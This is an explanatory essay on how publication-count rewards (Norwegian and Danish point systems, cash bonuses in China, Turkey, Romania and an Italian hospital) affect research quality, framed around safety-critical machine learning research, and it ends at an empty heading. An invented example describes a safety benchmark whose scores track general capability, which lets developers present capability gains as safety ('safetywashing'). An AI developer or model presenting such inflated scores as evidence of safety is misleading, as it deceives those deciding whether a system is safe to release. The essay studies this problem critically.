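# Publication-counting research incentives and the quality of safety-critical machine learning research

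## Publication counts and four meanings of research quality

Governments, universities and employers often reward research by counting publications. A ministry may divide money among universities partly by how many papers their staff produce, and a hiring committee may prefer the candidate with more publications. A count-based reward is any reward that grows with the number of publications, whether money, a job, a grant or standing among colleagues. Such rewards are attractive because a clerk can count papers, whereas judging them takes experts with time to read them. The usual worry is that researchers will publish more papers without doing better research.

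The worry is more serious when other people act on the results. Safety-critical machine learning research is research that people rely on to decide whether an AI system is safe to build, release or keep running. A company about to release a chatbot may consult a published test of whether the model helps users write malicious software. Engineers who let an AI agent work unattended may trust a paper on how often a second model, used as a monitor, detects the agent's misbehavior. If the test or the paper is wrong, they take a risk they thought they had ruled out. How does rewarding researchers for the number of papers they publish affect the research used in these decisions?

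### Who gets the money, and for what

Performance-based funding is a national system that divides part of university research money according to past results. According to the consultancy Technopolis Group, the first such system was Britain's Research Assessment Exercise in 1986, in which academics reviewed work that universities submitted. More countries adopted such systems from about 2000, and most of them used publication statistics instead of reviewers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes both approaches among EU member states, along with mixed systems in which reviewers consult the statistics.

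Under the statistical approach, a ministry applies a publication indicator, a formula that turns an institution's publications into a score for dividing money. If the total sum is fixed, a university with 5 percent of the national score receives 5 percent of the sum, and one more paper earns it slightly more at the expense of all the others. Norway and Denmark both paid universities this way but have since stopped. According to the Research on Research Institute, Norway's system covered only a small share of research funding and assessed each organization as a whole. A researcher gets no money from the ministry under such a formula, so any pressure on her has to come through her employer.

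A cash bonus, by contrast, goes directly to the author. The physics department of Nanjing University began paying its researchers $25 a paper around 1990, and other Chinese universities copied the policy. In *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 policy documents from 100 Chinese universities and found payments ranging from $30 to $165,000 for one paper in a journal on the Web of Science, a large citation database. Each university wrote its own rules, and some kept them confidential to avoid competition from the others. In early 2020 China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying the bonuses, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Many universities in middle-income countries still tie payments to publication in the top quarter of a journal ranking because they lack the reviewers to assess the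 work directly, according to *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?* (2026).

Britain still uses panels, now under the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which replaced the older exercise and guides the division of about £2 billion a year among institutions. The next round, REF 2029 (2025), will have 34 expert sub-panels, each grading the submissions in one subject area. Research outputs make up 55 percent of the overall grade, case studies of the wider impact of research 25 percent, and the research environment 20 percent.

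This differs from a count because submissions are capped. Under the output rules of REF 2029 (2025), a department submits 2.5 outputs for each full-time research post, so a department with 40 posts submits 100, whether it published 150 papers in the period or 600. Another paper helps only if the reviewers would rate it above the weakest of those 100. The drawback is the work involved. When the funding bodies consulted British universities about the design, the universities put a proportionate bureaucratic burden among their top three priorities.

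Career advancement can also depend on publication counts, often without a national rule requiring it. Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan, whose article in *Science* is the subject of The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011), treated promotion, tenure and salary as a type of incentive separate from cash bonuses and departmental funding. They put the British exercise under departmental funding because they sorted incentives by who benefits. If incentives are sorted by whether they reward an extra paper, the British panel is the only one in a separate group, since national formulas, cash bonuses and hiring committees that count publications all do.

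### Four things people call quality

People use "research quality" to mean at least four different things, and whether such payments make research worse depends on which one they mean.

Prestige is the standing of the journal, conference, book publisher or website where a paper appears. From the day of publication, a weak paper in a famous journal has as much prestige as a strong paper in the same issue. Citation impact is how often other authors cite a paper compared with papers from the same field and year. A paper with 30 citations scores 3 if the average for its field and year is 10. Without the comparison, older papers would tend to score higher because they have had longer to collect citations. An author who cites a paper to attack it raises its score as much as one who builds on it.

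Rigor is how well a study's methods support its claims, and it can be judged by whether the results hold when someone checks them. The REF's older *Main Panel A supplementary criteria* tells reviewers to look for rigor in "design, method, execution and analysis". Usefulness is how much a result helps someone make a better decision or build a safer system. A rigorous result is not useful if nobody faces the question it answers, but even a rough answer may be useful when the question is urgent.

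Anyone with a good database can look up the venue and citations of every paper a country produces. Establishing rigor and usefulness takes far more work, usually one paper at a time. Even expert grades tend to blend them with other things. REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* used a single grade for "originality, significance and rigour" and reserved four stars for work that was world-leading in all three.

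An invented example shows how the four meanings differ. A university team builds a safety benchmark, a set of test questions with a scoring rule, meant to measure how reliably a language model avoids causing harm. A leading machine learning conference accepts the paper. Developers quote their models' scores in product announcements, and after two years the paper has five times as many citations as the average paper from its field and year.

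Then a doctoral student investigates what the benchmark measures, using a procedure from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). She collects the scores of two dozen models on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. From these she extracts the dimension along which the models differ most (the first principal component) and uses each model's position on it as a score for general capability. She then computes the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on the safety benchmark. The correlation is 0.9, whereas Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.4 as low.

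That figure alone does not show that the benchmark is flawed, since more capable models might really be safer in some respects. So the student compares two equally capable versions of one model, only one of which was trained to avoid harm. Both get the same score, so the benchmark is measuring general ability, and a developer can get a higher "safety" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety.

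The benchmark paper keeps its prestige, and its citation impact may grow as critics cite it. Its rigor is poor because its numbers don't support its claim, although anyone who reruns the test will get the same numbers. It lacks construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. The benchmark is worse than useless for safety decisions because a company that releases the higher-scoring of two models may be releasing the more dangerous one, and would have been more careful without the benchmark. The student's paper is rigorous and useful. If it comes out at a small workshop and six people cite it, it will have little prestige or citation impact, but it will add one to a publication count, just as the benchmark paper does.

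### Goodhart's law

Paper counts can indicate quality only while researchers who publish more also tend to do better work. Goodhart's law is the standard warning about such proxies. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

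Taken literally, Goodhart's law is only about the measure. Suppose that researchers at a university who publish four papers a year do more careful work than those who publish two. The university starts to pay by the paper, and the two-paper researchers respond by splitting each study in half. Everyone now publishes four papers, so the count no longer identifies the careful researchers, as the law predicts, but the studies are no less careful than before. The research itself would get worse only if something else changed, for instance if researchers stopped rechecking their data to make time for writing. Goodhart's law does not predict that this will happen, or which of the four kinds of quality would decline first.

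El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, put this distinction into mathematics. They write

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They then look only at the candidates with the highest M and ask whether M and G still go together among them. If the correlation has dropped to about zero, pushing M higher is useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If it has turned negative, pushing M higher does harm, and the law is strong.

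Which of these happens depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. When G and ξ both follow a bell curve, the correlation fades so slowly that the measure stays informative under all but very severe selection. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, huge errors are common enough to dominate the top of the ranking, and the law can become strong. For thick-tailed cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least the top 49 percent if the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9 in the whole population. Safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The discrepancy for paper counts could well have a thick tail if a few people put their names on hundreds of papers they hardly worked on.

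These results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption and found that the nature of the effect stayed the same when extremes are rare in both the goal and the discrepancy. For thick-tailed discrepancies, they constructed an example in which optimizing the measure too hard backfires.

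The basic model describes a choice among existing candidates, which is roughly the choice a hiring committee faces. Paying per paper also changes how the candidates behave, and the size and direction of that change can be determined only from data.

### Why a rise after a reform proves little

Comparing publication counts before and after a reform is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because counts can rise for other reasons. Between 1995 and 2013, while cash bonuses spread through Chinese universities, China's yearly output of Web of Science papers rose from 13,134 to 232,070. Over the same period, according to Quan and colleagues, its spending on research and development rose from $5.23 billion to $177.70 billion. Many of those papers would presumably have appeared without any bonus. Elsewhere, a database might have added journals, or a government might have introduced a reform because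 output was already rising.

A comparison group of countries, universities or researchers that did not undergo a reform gives an estimate of what would have happened over the same years without it. *Do Publication Metrics Distort Research Effort?* compares Thailand, which reformed its higher education in 2019, with Singapore. The study looks for an unusually large number of Thai papers in journals just above the cutoff for the top quarter of the ranking. If this pattern began in Thailand after 2019 and never appeared in Singapore, it would be hard to attribute to a worldwide trend in publishing.

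A difference-in-differences estimate is the change in the group with the reform minus the change in the group without it. Suppose papers per researcher rise from 1.0 to 1.5 in a country that adopts a publication indicator, and from 0.8 to 1.1 in a neighboring country that does not. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 papers per researcher, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first country alone would give 0.5. The two countries need not start from the same level, but the estimate is right only if the first country would have changed by as much as the second had it not adopted the indicator. Researchers usually check whether the two countries moved in parallel before the reform. Parallel trends make the assumption more plausible, but a new grant program that started in only one of the countries in the same year would still bias the estimate.

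## How the Norwegian and Danish point systems worked

Norway's government first used publications to divide money among universities in its 2006 budget, counting work from 2004. Until then, the research part of the budget had depended partly on how many tenured researchers each institution employed, a measure that neither the ministry nor the institutions liked. Officials had considered British-style panels but found them too bureaucratic, according to *Kvalitet i vitenskapelig publisering* (2024), a report by Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget, the national board that manages the system. They also decided against letting the Research Council of Norway hand out more of the money, because that would have given universities less freedom to set their own priorities.

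In 2004 the ministry asked the Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions to design a formula. The universities' own records were too messy to use for counting publications. The journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, for example, appeared under 21 different spellings, and nobody had distinguished research books from other books. The association therefore designed a national record of publications along with the formula.

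### The register and the two levels

A publication earns points only if its venue (the journal, series, book publisher or website that issues it) is on a national register. The first version listed 13,869 periodicals and series and 450 publishers, according to the Norwegian Association of Higher Education Institutions' *A Bibliometric Model for Performance-based Budgeting of Research Institutions*. For a venue to be approved, at least one expert with no ties to the publisher or the author must review each manuscript. No more than two-thirds of the venue's publications can come from one institution, so a university cannot earn points through a journal it runs for its own staff.

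The institutions themselves check that each publication presents new insight in a form that other researchers can verify or use. The *Reporting instructions (NVI)* from Sikt, the public agency that collects the data, exclude editorials, commentaries, debate pieces and book reviews, even from approved journals. A short comment exposing an error in a published article therefore earns no points, although the article earned full points. A replication published as a full article would presumably count, since its results are new.

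Approved venues are on level 1 unless the national board promotes them to level 2, the class for the leading venues in each field. Committees for 70 fields nominate candidates, and the board makes the final decision. Level 2 should hold about 20 percent of a field's publications, not 20 percent of its venues, so a journal with 2,000 papers a year takes up as much of the quota as 20 journals with 100 papers each. Since 2021 the register has also had a "level X" for venues of doubtful quality, according to *Publication Channels and Publication Points*, a guide from HVL, a university in western Norway.

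The committees judge venues and never look at individual papers, so the higher rate is a payment for prestige.

### Weights, and when splitting a study pays

The score is measured in publication points, which each publication earns according to its type and the level of its venue.

| Publication type | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Book by one author or team | 5 | 8 |
| Article in a journal or series | 1 | 3 |
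| Chapter in an edited book | 0.7 | 1 |

Sikt's *Rapportering av vitenskapelig publisering i helsesektoren, instituttsektoren og UH-sektoren* (2025), the official instructions for work published in 2025, lists these weights. They are the same as when the system began. The association had proposed 5 points for a level 2 article, but the system started with 3.

A proceedings paper is a peer-reviewed paper published by a conference. It counts as a journal article if the proceedings appear in an approved series with an ISSN, the identifying number for periodicals. If the proceedings have only an ISBN and an approved publisher, the paper counts as a book chapter. At level 2, the same paper could earn 3 points as an article or 1 point as a chapter.

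Three level 1 articles earn as much as one level 2 article. Suppose a team can either submit a study whole to a level 2 journal or cut it into smaller articles for level 1 journals. Let p be the chance that the level 2 journal accepts the whole study, and assume that a level 1 journal will take anything the team sends. If the level 2 journal rejects the study, the team publishes it whole at level 1. The expected number of points for the undivided study is then

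3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

With a 30 percent chance of acceptance at level 2, the undivided study earns an expected 1.6 points, while two halves earn 2. Halving the study earns more points whenever the chance is below 50 percent, and cutting it into three earns more unless acceptance is certain. Under the association's original proposal of 5 points for level 2, the undivided study would have earned an expected 1 + 4p points, or 2.2 in this example. Halving would then have earned more only if the chance was below 25 percent. Under either weight, a study with no chance at level 2 earns twice as many points when cut in half.

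According to the *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator* (2014), by a team at Aarhus University in Denmark, the two levels were meant to keep researchers from producing more articles of lower quality. With a flat rate of one point per article, splitting a study in two would always double its points. The two levels weaken this incentive, but it remains for any team that doubts its chances at a leading journal. The deterrents to splitting are mostly outside the formula. Each part needs its own write-up and has to convince its own reviewers that it contains something new, and the points go to the team's employer.

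### Sharing a paper among institutions

When several institutions produce a paper together, the formula divides the credit among them according to author shares. Each pairing of an author with an institution is one share, so an author who lists two universities has two shares.

Let w be the weight from the table, n the total number of author shares and a the number that belong to one institution. Under the old rule, the institution's points were

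w × a/n

For publications from 2015 onward, they are

w × √(a/n) × c

where c is 1.3 if any author lists a foreign institution and 1 otherwise, according to Cristin's *Calculation of points for academic publications*, a guide from what was then the national research database. Universities had no bonus for co-authors elsewhere under the old rule, although hospitals and research institutes did. A paper from a single institution earns the full w under both rules, however many authors it has.

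For a level 2 article with two authors at the University of Oslo and two at the University of Bergen, Oslo got 3 × 2/4 = 1.5 points under the old rule and gets 3 × √0.5 = 2.12 under the new one. If the other two authors work in Stockholm instead, Oslo gets 2.12 × 1.3 = 2.76 points, almost as much as if it had produced the article alone.

The board changed the rule because the Aarhus evaluators had found that fields with few authors per paper earned too many points. *Fagfeltnøytralitet*, Gunnar Sivertsen's presentation for the board, compared the two rules using the 2011 and 2012 publications of more than 14,000 researchers. Under the old rule, the average researcher in medicine and health contributed to 6.3 publications but earned only 1.5 points, while the average humanities researcher contributed to 3.7 publications and earned 3.9 points. This made a university with a large medical school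 look less productive than one with a large humanities faculty. Under the new rule, the averages were 4.5 points in medicine and health and 4.6 in the humanities, and those in the other three groups of fields were between 4.4 and 4.7.

The square root also reduces the reward for adding names. Suppose Oslo adds a third author to the article it shares with Bergen, giving it three of the five shares. Under the old rule, Oslo's points would have risen from 1.5 to 1.8, a gain of 20 percent. Under the new rule, they rise from 2.12 to 2.32, or about 10 percent, and Bergen's points fall from 2.12 to 1.90.

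Adding institutions does raise the total. The two universities together get 4.24 points for an article that used to bring them 3. In *Om endringen og bruken av publiseringspoeng* (2016), Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget acknowledged that some people saw the change as encouragement to credit more authors and institutions than is reasonable. It replied that a university still gets less than the full weight whenever it shares a paper with another institution.

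That is true of Norwegian partners but not always of foreign ones. Three Oslo authors who publish a level 2 article by themselves earn their university 3 points. If they add one author from Stockholm, Oslo has three of the four shares and gets 3 × √0.75 × 1.3 = 3.38 points. A foreign partner raises a university's points whenever the university keeps more than about 59 percent of the shares, because 1.3 times the square root of its share then exceeds 1. This gives research groups a reason to find a colleague abroad, and the university gets the same points whether the colleague did a quarter of the work or only read the draft.

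### A fixed pot of money

Norway used publication points to divide a fixed sum, according to *Finansiering av universiteter og høyskoler*, an expert report published by the Norwegian government. A point therefore had no set value. In *The Norwegian Model in Norway*, Sivertsen (2018), who had advised on the system's design from the beginning, put this sum at less than 2 percent of the sector's total expenses and the value of one point at less than 3,000 euros.

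If ten universities have 1,000 points each and share a pot of 30 million euros, a point is worth 3,000 euros. If one of them then raises its points by 20 percent, it has 1,200 of 10,200 points, and its share rises from 10 percent to about 11.8 percent. It gains roughly 529,000 euros, and each of the other nine loses about 59,000.

If all ten raise their points by 20 percent, the total is 12,000 and every university is back at 10 percent. Each point is then worth 2,500 euros, a sixth less than before, and the universities are publishing 20 percent more for the same money. None of them can safely stop, though, because a university that stayed at 1,000 points while the others went to 1,200 would fall to a share of about 8.5 percent.

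The size of a university also matters. If B is the pot, T the total number of points and s the university's share of them, one more point brings in approximately

(B/T) × (1 − s)

The last factor appears because an extra point slightly lowers the value of all the points the university already has. A university with 10 percent of the points gains 90 percent of the going rate for each extra point, while one with 30 percent gains only 70 percent. The largest universities therefore have the weakest incentive to publish more. A change that gives everyone more points, as the square root did, brings no extra money into the sector.

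### What Denmark changed

The Danish government originally wanted an international panel to assess its universities, but it soon turned to indicators. After almost two years of disputes over what to measure, it asked the universities to propose a model. Politicians adopted the resulting compromise in June 2009. The publication indicator counted for 25 percent of a larger formula that also included education (45 percent), external research funding (20 percent) and PhD degrees (10 percent). The formula applied only to a pool of money added to core funding, the general grant that universities receive for research.

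Danish officials borrowed the Norwegian register and levels but changed many of the details. Aarhus University's *The Bibliometric Research Indicator (BFI)*, titled after the Danish system, lists the weights. Proceedings papers earned the same as journal articles, 1 point on level 1 and 3 on level 2. From 2018 the expert committee in each field could also put a few excellent journals and series on a third level, where an article earned 5 points. Fields that did so had 80 percent of the world's output on level 1, 17.5 percent on level 2 and 2.5 percent on level 3. Fields without a third level had 22.5 percent on level 2. A book earned 5 or 8 points, as in Norway, but a chapter from a book publisher earned 0.5 points on level 1 or 2 points on level 2, and the level 2 figure was twice Norway's. Denmark also gave points for patents and 5 points for a doctoral thesis, which is separate from a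 PhD dissertation. At first it counted PhD dissertations too, although PhD degrees already had their own 10 percent of the larger formula. It later removed the dissertations.

Norway funded all fields from a single pot, which is why the imbalance between medicine and the humanities caused so much trouble. Denmark divided its pot into four, one for each main academic area, so the value of a point differed between areas. If two areas had DKK 60 million each, and researchers earned 10,000 points in one and 5,000 in the other, a point would be worth DKK 6,000 in the first and DKK 12,000 in the second. Extra publications in one area could therefore reduce funding only for the same area at other universities.

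The amount Denmark distributed for publications was also much less predictable than Norway's, and it grew. Each year the government took 2 percent from the core funding it had already allocated and returned it to the universities through the formula. The sum assigned to publications rose from DKK 80 million in 2010, about 1 percent of core funding, to DKK 522.5 million in 2018, about 6 percent. The publication indicator did not reach its full weight until 2012, which is probably why another figure for 2010 is only DKK 30 million. Norway's indicator accounted for about 1.6 percent of university funding in 2017. Denmark's share rose from below that level to almost four times it, with hardly any public debate.

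Much less money moved between universities than these sums suggest, because universities would have received most of it under any reasonable formula. For example, a Danish university might have had 11 percent of the points in 2018 but would have got 10 percent of the money without the publication indicator. Its gain would have been 1 percent of DKK 522.5 million, or about DKK 5.2 million. That is roughly 0.6 percent of a core grant of DKK 850 million. The university's leaders might well notice such a sum, but it would hardly determine which departments they could afford.

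It was also unclear what Denmark wanted from the system. In an interview in *Fastfrosset indikator* (Dalland, 2023), Jesper Schneider said that Norway had a clear aim, which was to encourage more publishing across a large and varied group of institutions. Schneider, a professor at Aarhus University, advised the Danish ministry in 2009 and later helped evaluate the Norwegian system. He said that Denmark had fewer institutions and that he could see no comparable aim there. He guessed cautiously that the governments of the time simply liked incentives, and that publications were fairly easy to reward.

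### How both systems ended

On 3 December 2021 the Danish government agreed with every party in parliament except Venstre on a new division of core research funding, according to the Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet (2022), the ministry for higher education and research. The agreement froze the publication indicator. All related activities ceased that month, according to Aarhus University's *BFI close down*. The agreement also gave some of the younger universities DKK 280 million in new core funding. For the first payments, the Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet (2021) named four universities and a sum for each.

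Officially, the indicator was frozen because it cost too much to administer. Schneider told Dalland that this was probably not the whole truth. He accepted that registering publications and running the expert committees cost money, but thought the indicator ended mainly because some opponents had persuaded politicians to drop it.

Two further facts support his doubts about the cost argument. Researchers at Aarhus still had to register their publications after the freeze. In Norway, Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget estimated that reporting publications took up 96.4 percent of the resources used by the whole system, the register 2.4 percent and the expert committees 1.2 percent. If Danish costs were divided in a similar way, closing the committees saved very little as long as registration continued. The universities may still have saved some work on quality checks, which no longer affected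 funding.

After the indicator was frozen, Danish universities continued to receive the publication money in the proportions of the 2020 count until 2024. By the summer of 2023 the government had still not announced a replacement, although Schneider had contributed to a 2019 report for the ministry with proposals for one. According to *Orientering om finansloven for 2026*, a budget letter from the Danish agency for higher education and research (Uddannelses- og Forskningsstyrelsen), a pool of core funding is still distributed under a "results model". It is unclear what now determines the quarter of the formula that used to depend on publications, or whether the 2020 proportions still count.

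Norway took longer to drop its publication indicator and gave broader reasons. Regjeringen's expert report warned that indicators can never cover everything universities are supposed to do, so tasks without an indicator may suffer, and that using the same indicators for very different institutions may make them too alike. In March 2022 a committee led by Siri Hatlen proposed dropping the publication indicator as part of a simpler funding system, as Tidende (2022), a Norwegian dental journal, reported. The government announced the change a year later in the education ministry's white paper, *Utsyn over kompetansebehovet i Norge* (Kunnskapsdepartementet, 2023).

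The change took effect with the 2025 budget. Because the ministry used figures from two years earlier, the points for 2023 were the first to bring universities no money, according to Kanalregisteret's *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding of higher education* (2024). The government removed the other research indicators from university funding at the same time, including those for doctoral degrees and external grants, so the decision is weak evidence that it objected to publication points in particular.

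Research institutes and hospitals still use the system. In the performance-based part of the institutes' core grants, publications count for 33 percent, income from national commissions for 43 percent and international income for 20 percent. For 2024, the government proposed to distribute NOK 646 million to hospitals based on results, with 85 percent depending on a research indicator that combines publication points, doctoral degrees and external grants.

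Universities must still report their publications, partly because many papers have authors in more than one sector. In 2022, 82 percent of the hospitals' publications also had an author at a university or college. Several institutions and expert committees told the board that the universities' data might get worse now that funding no longer depends on the data. The board nevertheless recommended keeping a similar system, and all but one of its members wanted to keep the two levels. Those members also suggested expanding level 2 from 20 to 25 percent of publications, so that small fields could include a wider range of good venues.

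## How a national formula reaches individual researchers

The designers of the Norwegian indicator wrote in 2004 that a journal's standing is no basis for conclusions about an individual researcher, according to the *Evaluation of the Norwegian Publication Indicator*. Many researchers noticed the system even though only about 2 percent of the sector's money depended on it. In *How incentives trickle down*, Aagaard (2015) found that local practice in many places followed the national incentives closely. He treated this as a puzzle, because nobody was pressing universities to apply the formula internally.

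Alongside the warning, the 2004 plans included a conflicting statement that institutions must have internal budget models that pass the incentives further down. Only researchers write papers, so a formula that never reached them could not change what they published.

Most of the evidence on what happened inside the institutions comes from the full evaluation report, *Evaluering af den norske publiceringsindikator* (Aagaard, Bloch and colleagues, 2014). The evaluators sent a questionnaire to nearly 10,000 researchers, including PhD students, and 34.4 percent answered. They sent a second questionnaire to rectors, deans and department heads, and 219 of them (58.1 percent) answered. They also interviewed staff and read internal documents at two broad universities, a state college and a specialized single-faculty institution. The researchers' percentages are less reliable than the managers' because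 a smaller share replied, and those who did may have cared more about points than their colleagues.

### Internal budgets

The reward for a publication point usually shrank as it passed down through an institution. About half of the faculties received 50 to 100 percent of the money their publications had earned, and about a quarter received all of it or more. Twenty-two percent of departments received less than half.

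Managers had a lot of discretion over how the money was distributed. At one university, the central administration kept almost half of it. The natural science faculty then kept about half of its share, while the faculty of humanities and social sciences temporarily quadrupled its share before passing it on, because its leaders wanted to raise a level of publishing they thought too low. If a point brought the university 3,000 euros, it was worth roughly 750 euros to a physics department and 6,000 to a history department. The natural science departments considered the indicator almost meaningless, while the humanities and social science departments thought it extremely important.

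Some departments passed the money on to the author, usually for research expenses rather than as pay. One gave each researcher 4,000 kroner per point. Several departments also used publications to decide how much research time each person got, which most academics probably value more than a travel budget. In one faculty, staff needed approved publications to get research time, but their departments ignored levels and author shares. Other departments scaled research time to points. All of them told the evaluators that they considered the whole person and did not apply the number mechanically.

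A department could design a better measure but had to fund it itself. Textbooks, for example, earn no points, so a department that rewarded textbook writing would receive no money for it. Aagaard and colleagues found few good local models and little exchange between departments about what worked.

### Targets, rankings and careers

Managers set goals for points far more often than they tied money to them. Nearly 90 percent said their unit explicitly aimed to earn more points, and just over half set targets for the average number per researcher. Leaders at the state college wanted it to become a university and believed this required many more points. They set ambitious targets for points per full-time post and passed them down to the departments, although little money was at stake. Interviewees also said that NOKUT, which accredits Norwegian degree programs, examined individuals' publication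 data when deciding whether a department could offer a PhD.

Points also made it easy to publish league tables. The University of Bergen's *Topp 100 publikasjonspoeng 2014* listed its hundred highest-scoring researchers by name. The top researcher had 14 points from five publications, the third had 12.2 from 22, and the twelfth had 8 from one, which is the value of a level 2 book. FNI, a Norwegian research institute, announced that its staff had earned 2.91 points each in 2014, compared with an average of 1.09 at the country's social science institutes. The University of Oslo (2015) compared all eight Norwegian universities by points per academic post in a management report.

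Departments often used points in decisions about individuals, but the points were rarely decisive. Almost 70 percent of department heads used the indicator to assess how much each researcher published. When asked about promotion, pay and bonuses, 18.7 percent called it very important, 65.9 percent slightly important and 14.6 percent unimportant. Just over 20 percent reported individual pay supplements for points, and more than 40 percent used points as one criterion among several in pay negotiations. Researchers gave somewhat lower figures than department heads.

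Forty-seven percent of managers and more than 30 percent of researchers agreed that the indicator was a reasonable measure of an individual's performance, although its designers had ruled out that use. The indicator was used most in the humanities and social sciences. Managers in medicine and the natural sciences could already look up most of their staff's papers in international databases, but humanities deans had never had a figure for every member of staff.

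Henriksen (2018), in *The effect of bibliometric performance systems on Danish economists and political scientists*, interviewed nine economists and eight political scientists at one Danish university. The political science department had built on the national list by adding a third level of 32 journals to the two national ones, and it paid authors a personal bonus for publishing in those 32. Its advertisements for permanent posts gave extra weight to articles in five journals. The economists mostly ignored the national list because their department's promotion policy relied on a British journal ranking. One described a colleague who had "done the wrong thing" by publishing in "bad twos", journals that were on the Danish level 2 but ranked too low in the British guide to help with promotion.

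### Hunting for points

Researchers also apply the formula to themselves. Julie Rowlands and Susan Wright studied this in one natural science department and one humanities department at a Danish university in *Hunting for points* (2019). According to an abstract in the symposium *Critical and Feminist Perspectives on the Epistemic Governance of Research Practice*, they interviewed department heads, administrators and researchers from PhD students to full professors in late 2018. They also observed meetings and read documents. The indicator had much more effect in the humanities department, and most of all on young researchers with insecure jobs. Some of them reported choosing research that would earn points because they believed this would help them get hired or promoted.

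Others said the indicator did not influence them but then described ways it had. One postdoctoral researcher, after denying any effect on her work, said that she had sent PhD students the list of journals and urged them to aim for the high-scoring ones. When reminded of her earlier answer, she conceded, "It kind of infiltrates your brain" (Times Higher Education, *Researchers ‘unaware’ of extent of assessment influence*, 2020). Rowlands said that pressure to publish quickly in international journals had also affected which projects people chose and how they framed them. She called the work "a small case study", and it covered two departments, so it cannot show how common such behavior was in Denmark.

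### Swedish universities that copied the points

Sweden's national funding formula relied on external grants and on publications and citations in Web of Science, never on publication points. Even so, 11 of 27 Swedish higher education institutions were using the Norwegian model or parts of it by 2014, most often in the social sciences and humanities. All 11 had altered it. Some added points for conference papers or doctoral theses, and several did not divide credit among authors. Linnaeus University paid researchers individually once their points were worth more than 8,000 kronor and gave the top fifth an additional bonus.

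These Swedish universities had no national payment per point to pass on, but the Norwegian list gave them a ready-made measure that credits books and can be used in fields where citation databases cover little of the work. Swedish academics also found it useful, and some cited Norwegian levels in applications for promotion. In Norway, researchers sit on the committees that rank the journals, a safeguard the Swedish universities did not adopt. Only one of the 11 institutions, Umeå, let its own staff propose changes.

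### Paying the author directly

Studies from three countries give little support for the idea that paying authors directly has a larger effect than a weak national incentive that reaches them through many layers.

Turkey's research council, TÜBİTAK, has paid authors for articles in international journals since 1993, with higher rates for more cited journals and a maximum of about $3,000 in 2015. Tonta and Akbulut (2019), in *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?*, sampled 4,521 of the 225,923 articles that researchers in Turkey published between 2006 and 2015. Rewarded articles averaged 14.1 citations and the others 11.0, a gap of about half a citation a year, and the two groups appeared in journals of similar impact. This comparison is a weak test of the bonus because TÜBİTAK was stricter about science papers in the least cited journals, so rewarded papers should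 have been cited slightly more even if the money changed nothing. Researchers whose papers went unrewarded could also have applied, so the comparison lacks a group without access to the bonus.

Tonta had earlier used a stronger design, looking for a break in the trend of Turkish publications between 1976 and 2015. Yearly output grew from about 1,500 papers in 1993 to more than 28,000 in 2015, but he found no sign that the bonus had contributed. Some authors may still have published for the money. In 2015, more than 80 percent of the payments for anthropology went to articles in one predatory journal, a type that charges authors and hardly reviews their work. Most of the 127 articles that Turkish researchers published there had nothing to do with anthropology.

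Romania has paid researchers for published articles since 2007. Under the rules in force since 2010, most of the money goes to articles in the better half of each field's journals, with the top quarter earning more. In 2018, a researcher who published alone in a top-quarter journal could receive $1,522, more than twice the average monthly take-home pay. Officials check the database record and the journal's class without reading the article. *The citation impact of articles from which authors gained monetary rewards* (Vîiu and Păunescu, 2021) compared 10,281 rewarded articles from 2011 to 2015 with 1.9 million others from the same journals and years. The rewarded articles were spread almost evenly from the least to the most cited in their journals, so the state paid the same for articles with very different citation impact.

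Almost two-thirds of the Romanian articles fell below the world average for their field, but a few heavily cited papers pull that average up, so most papers anywhere fall below it. More than a third were below the world median, and a majority did at least as well as the typical paper. Vîiu and Păunescu had no comparison group of authors without access to the rewards, so their figures describe the articles Romania rewarded but cannot show whether authors would have written them anyway.

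A hospital in Rome provides the best comparison, because its publication bonus and public research funding began within about a year of each other. In 2017 it began paying doctors without university posts for each article they published, at €500 per point of the journal's impact factor (its average citations per article), up to €10,000 a year. For an article in a journal with an impact factor of 4, a first author with no co-author from the hospital received €2,000, while a later author who shared the article with a hospital colleague received €800. In 2018 the hospital gained a national research status that brought public funding for listed staff, mostly academics.

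In *Monetary incentives versus public funding in healthcare research*, Letta, Salmasi and Turati followed 584 staff from 2012 to 2022. They used difference-in-differences to compare three groups with staff who had access to neither scheme.

| Group | Change in number of papers |
|---|---|
| Bonus only | No significant change |
| Research funding only | About 60 percent more |
| Both | Significant increase |

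Citations per paper fell after the funding arrived, although total citations rose. Among doctors eligible for the bonus, citations per paper improved without an increase in output, which fits a bonus that paid more for papers in better-cited journals.

Letta and colleagues conclude that the bonus works only for doctors who also have research funding, but their data cannot quite establish this. Every doctor without a university post was eligible for the bonus, so no such doctors had funding alone, and the funding may explain the whole increase among those who had both. The hospital also chose who went on the funding list, partly by how active they were in research. The groups had moved in parallel before 2017, so selection is less likely to explain the entire 60 percent. The result for the bonus alone is easier to believe, because those doctors had been publishing about one paper every two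 years, and a payment after publication gave them no time or staff to write another.

### Whether the signal matters more than the money

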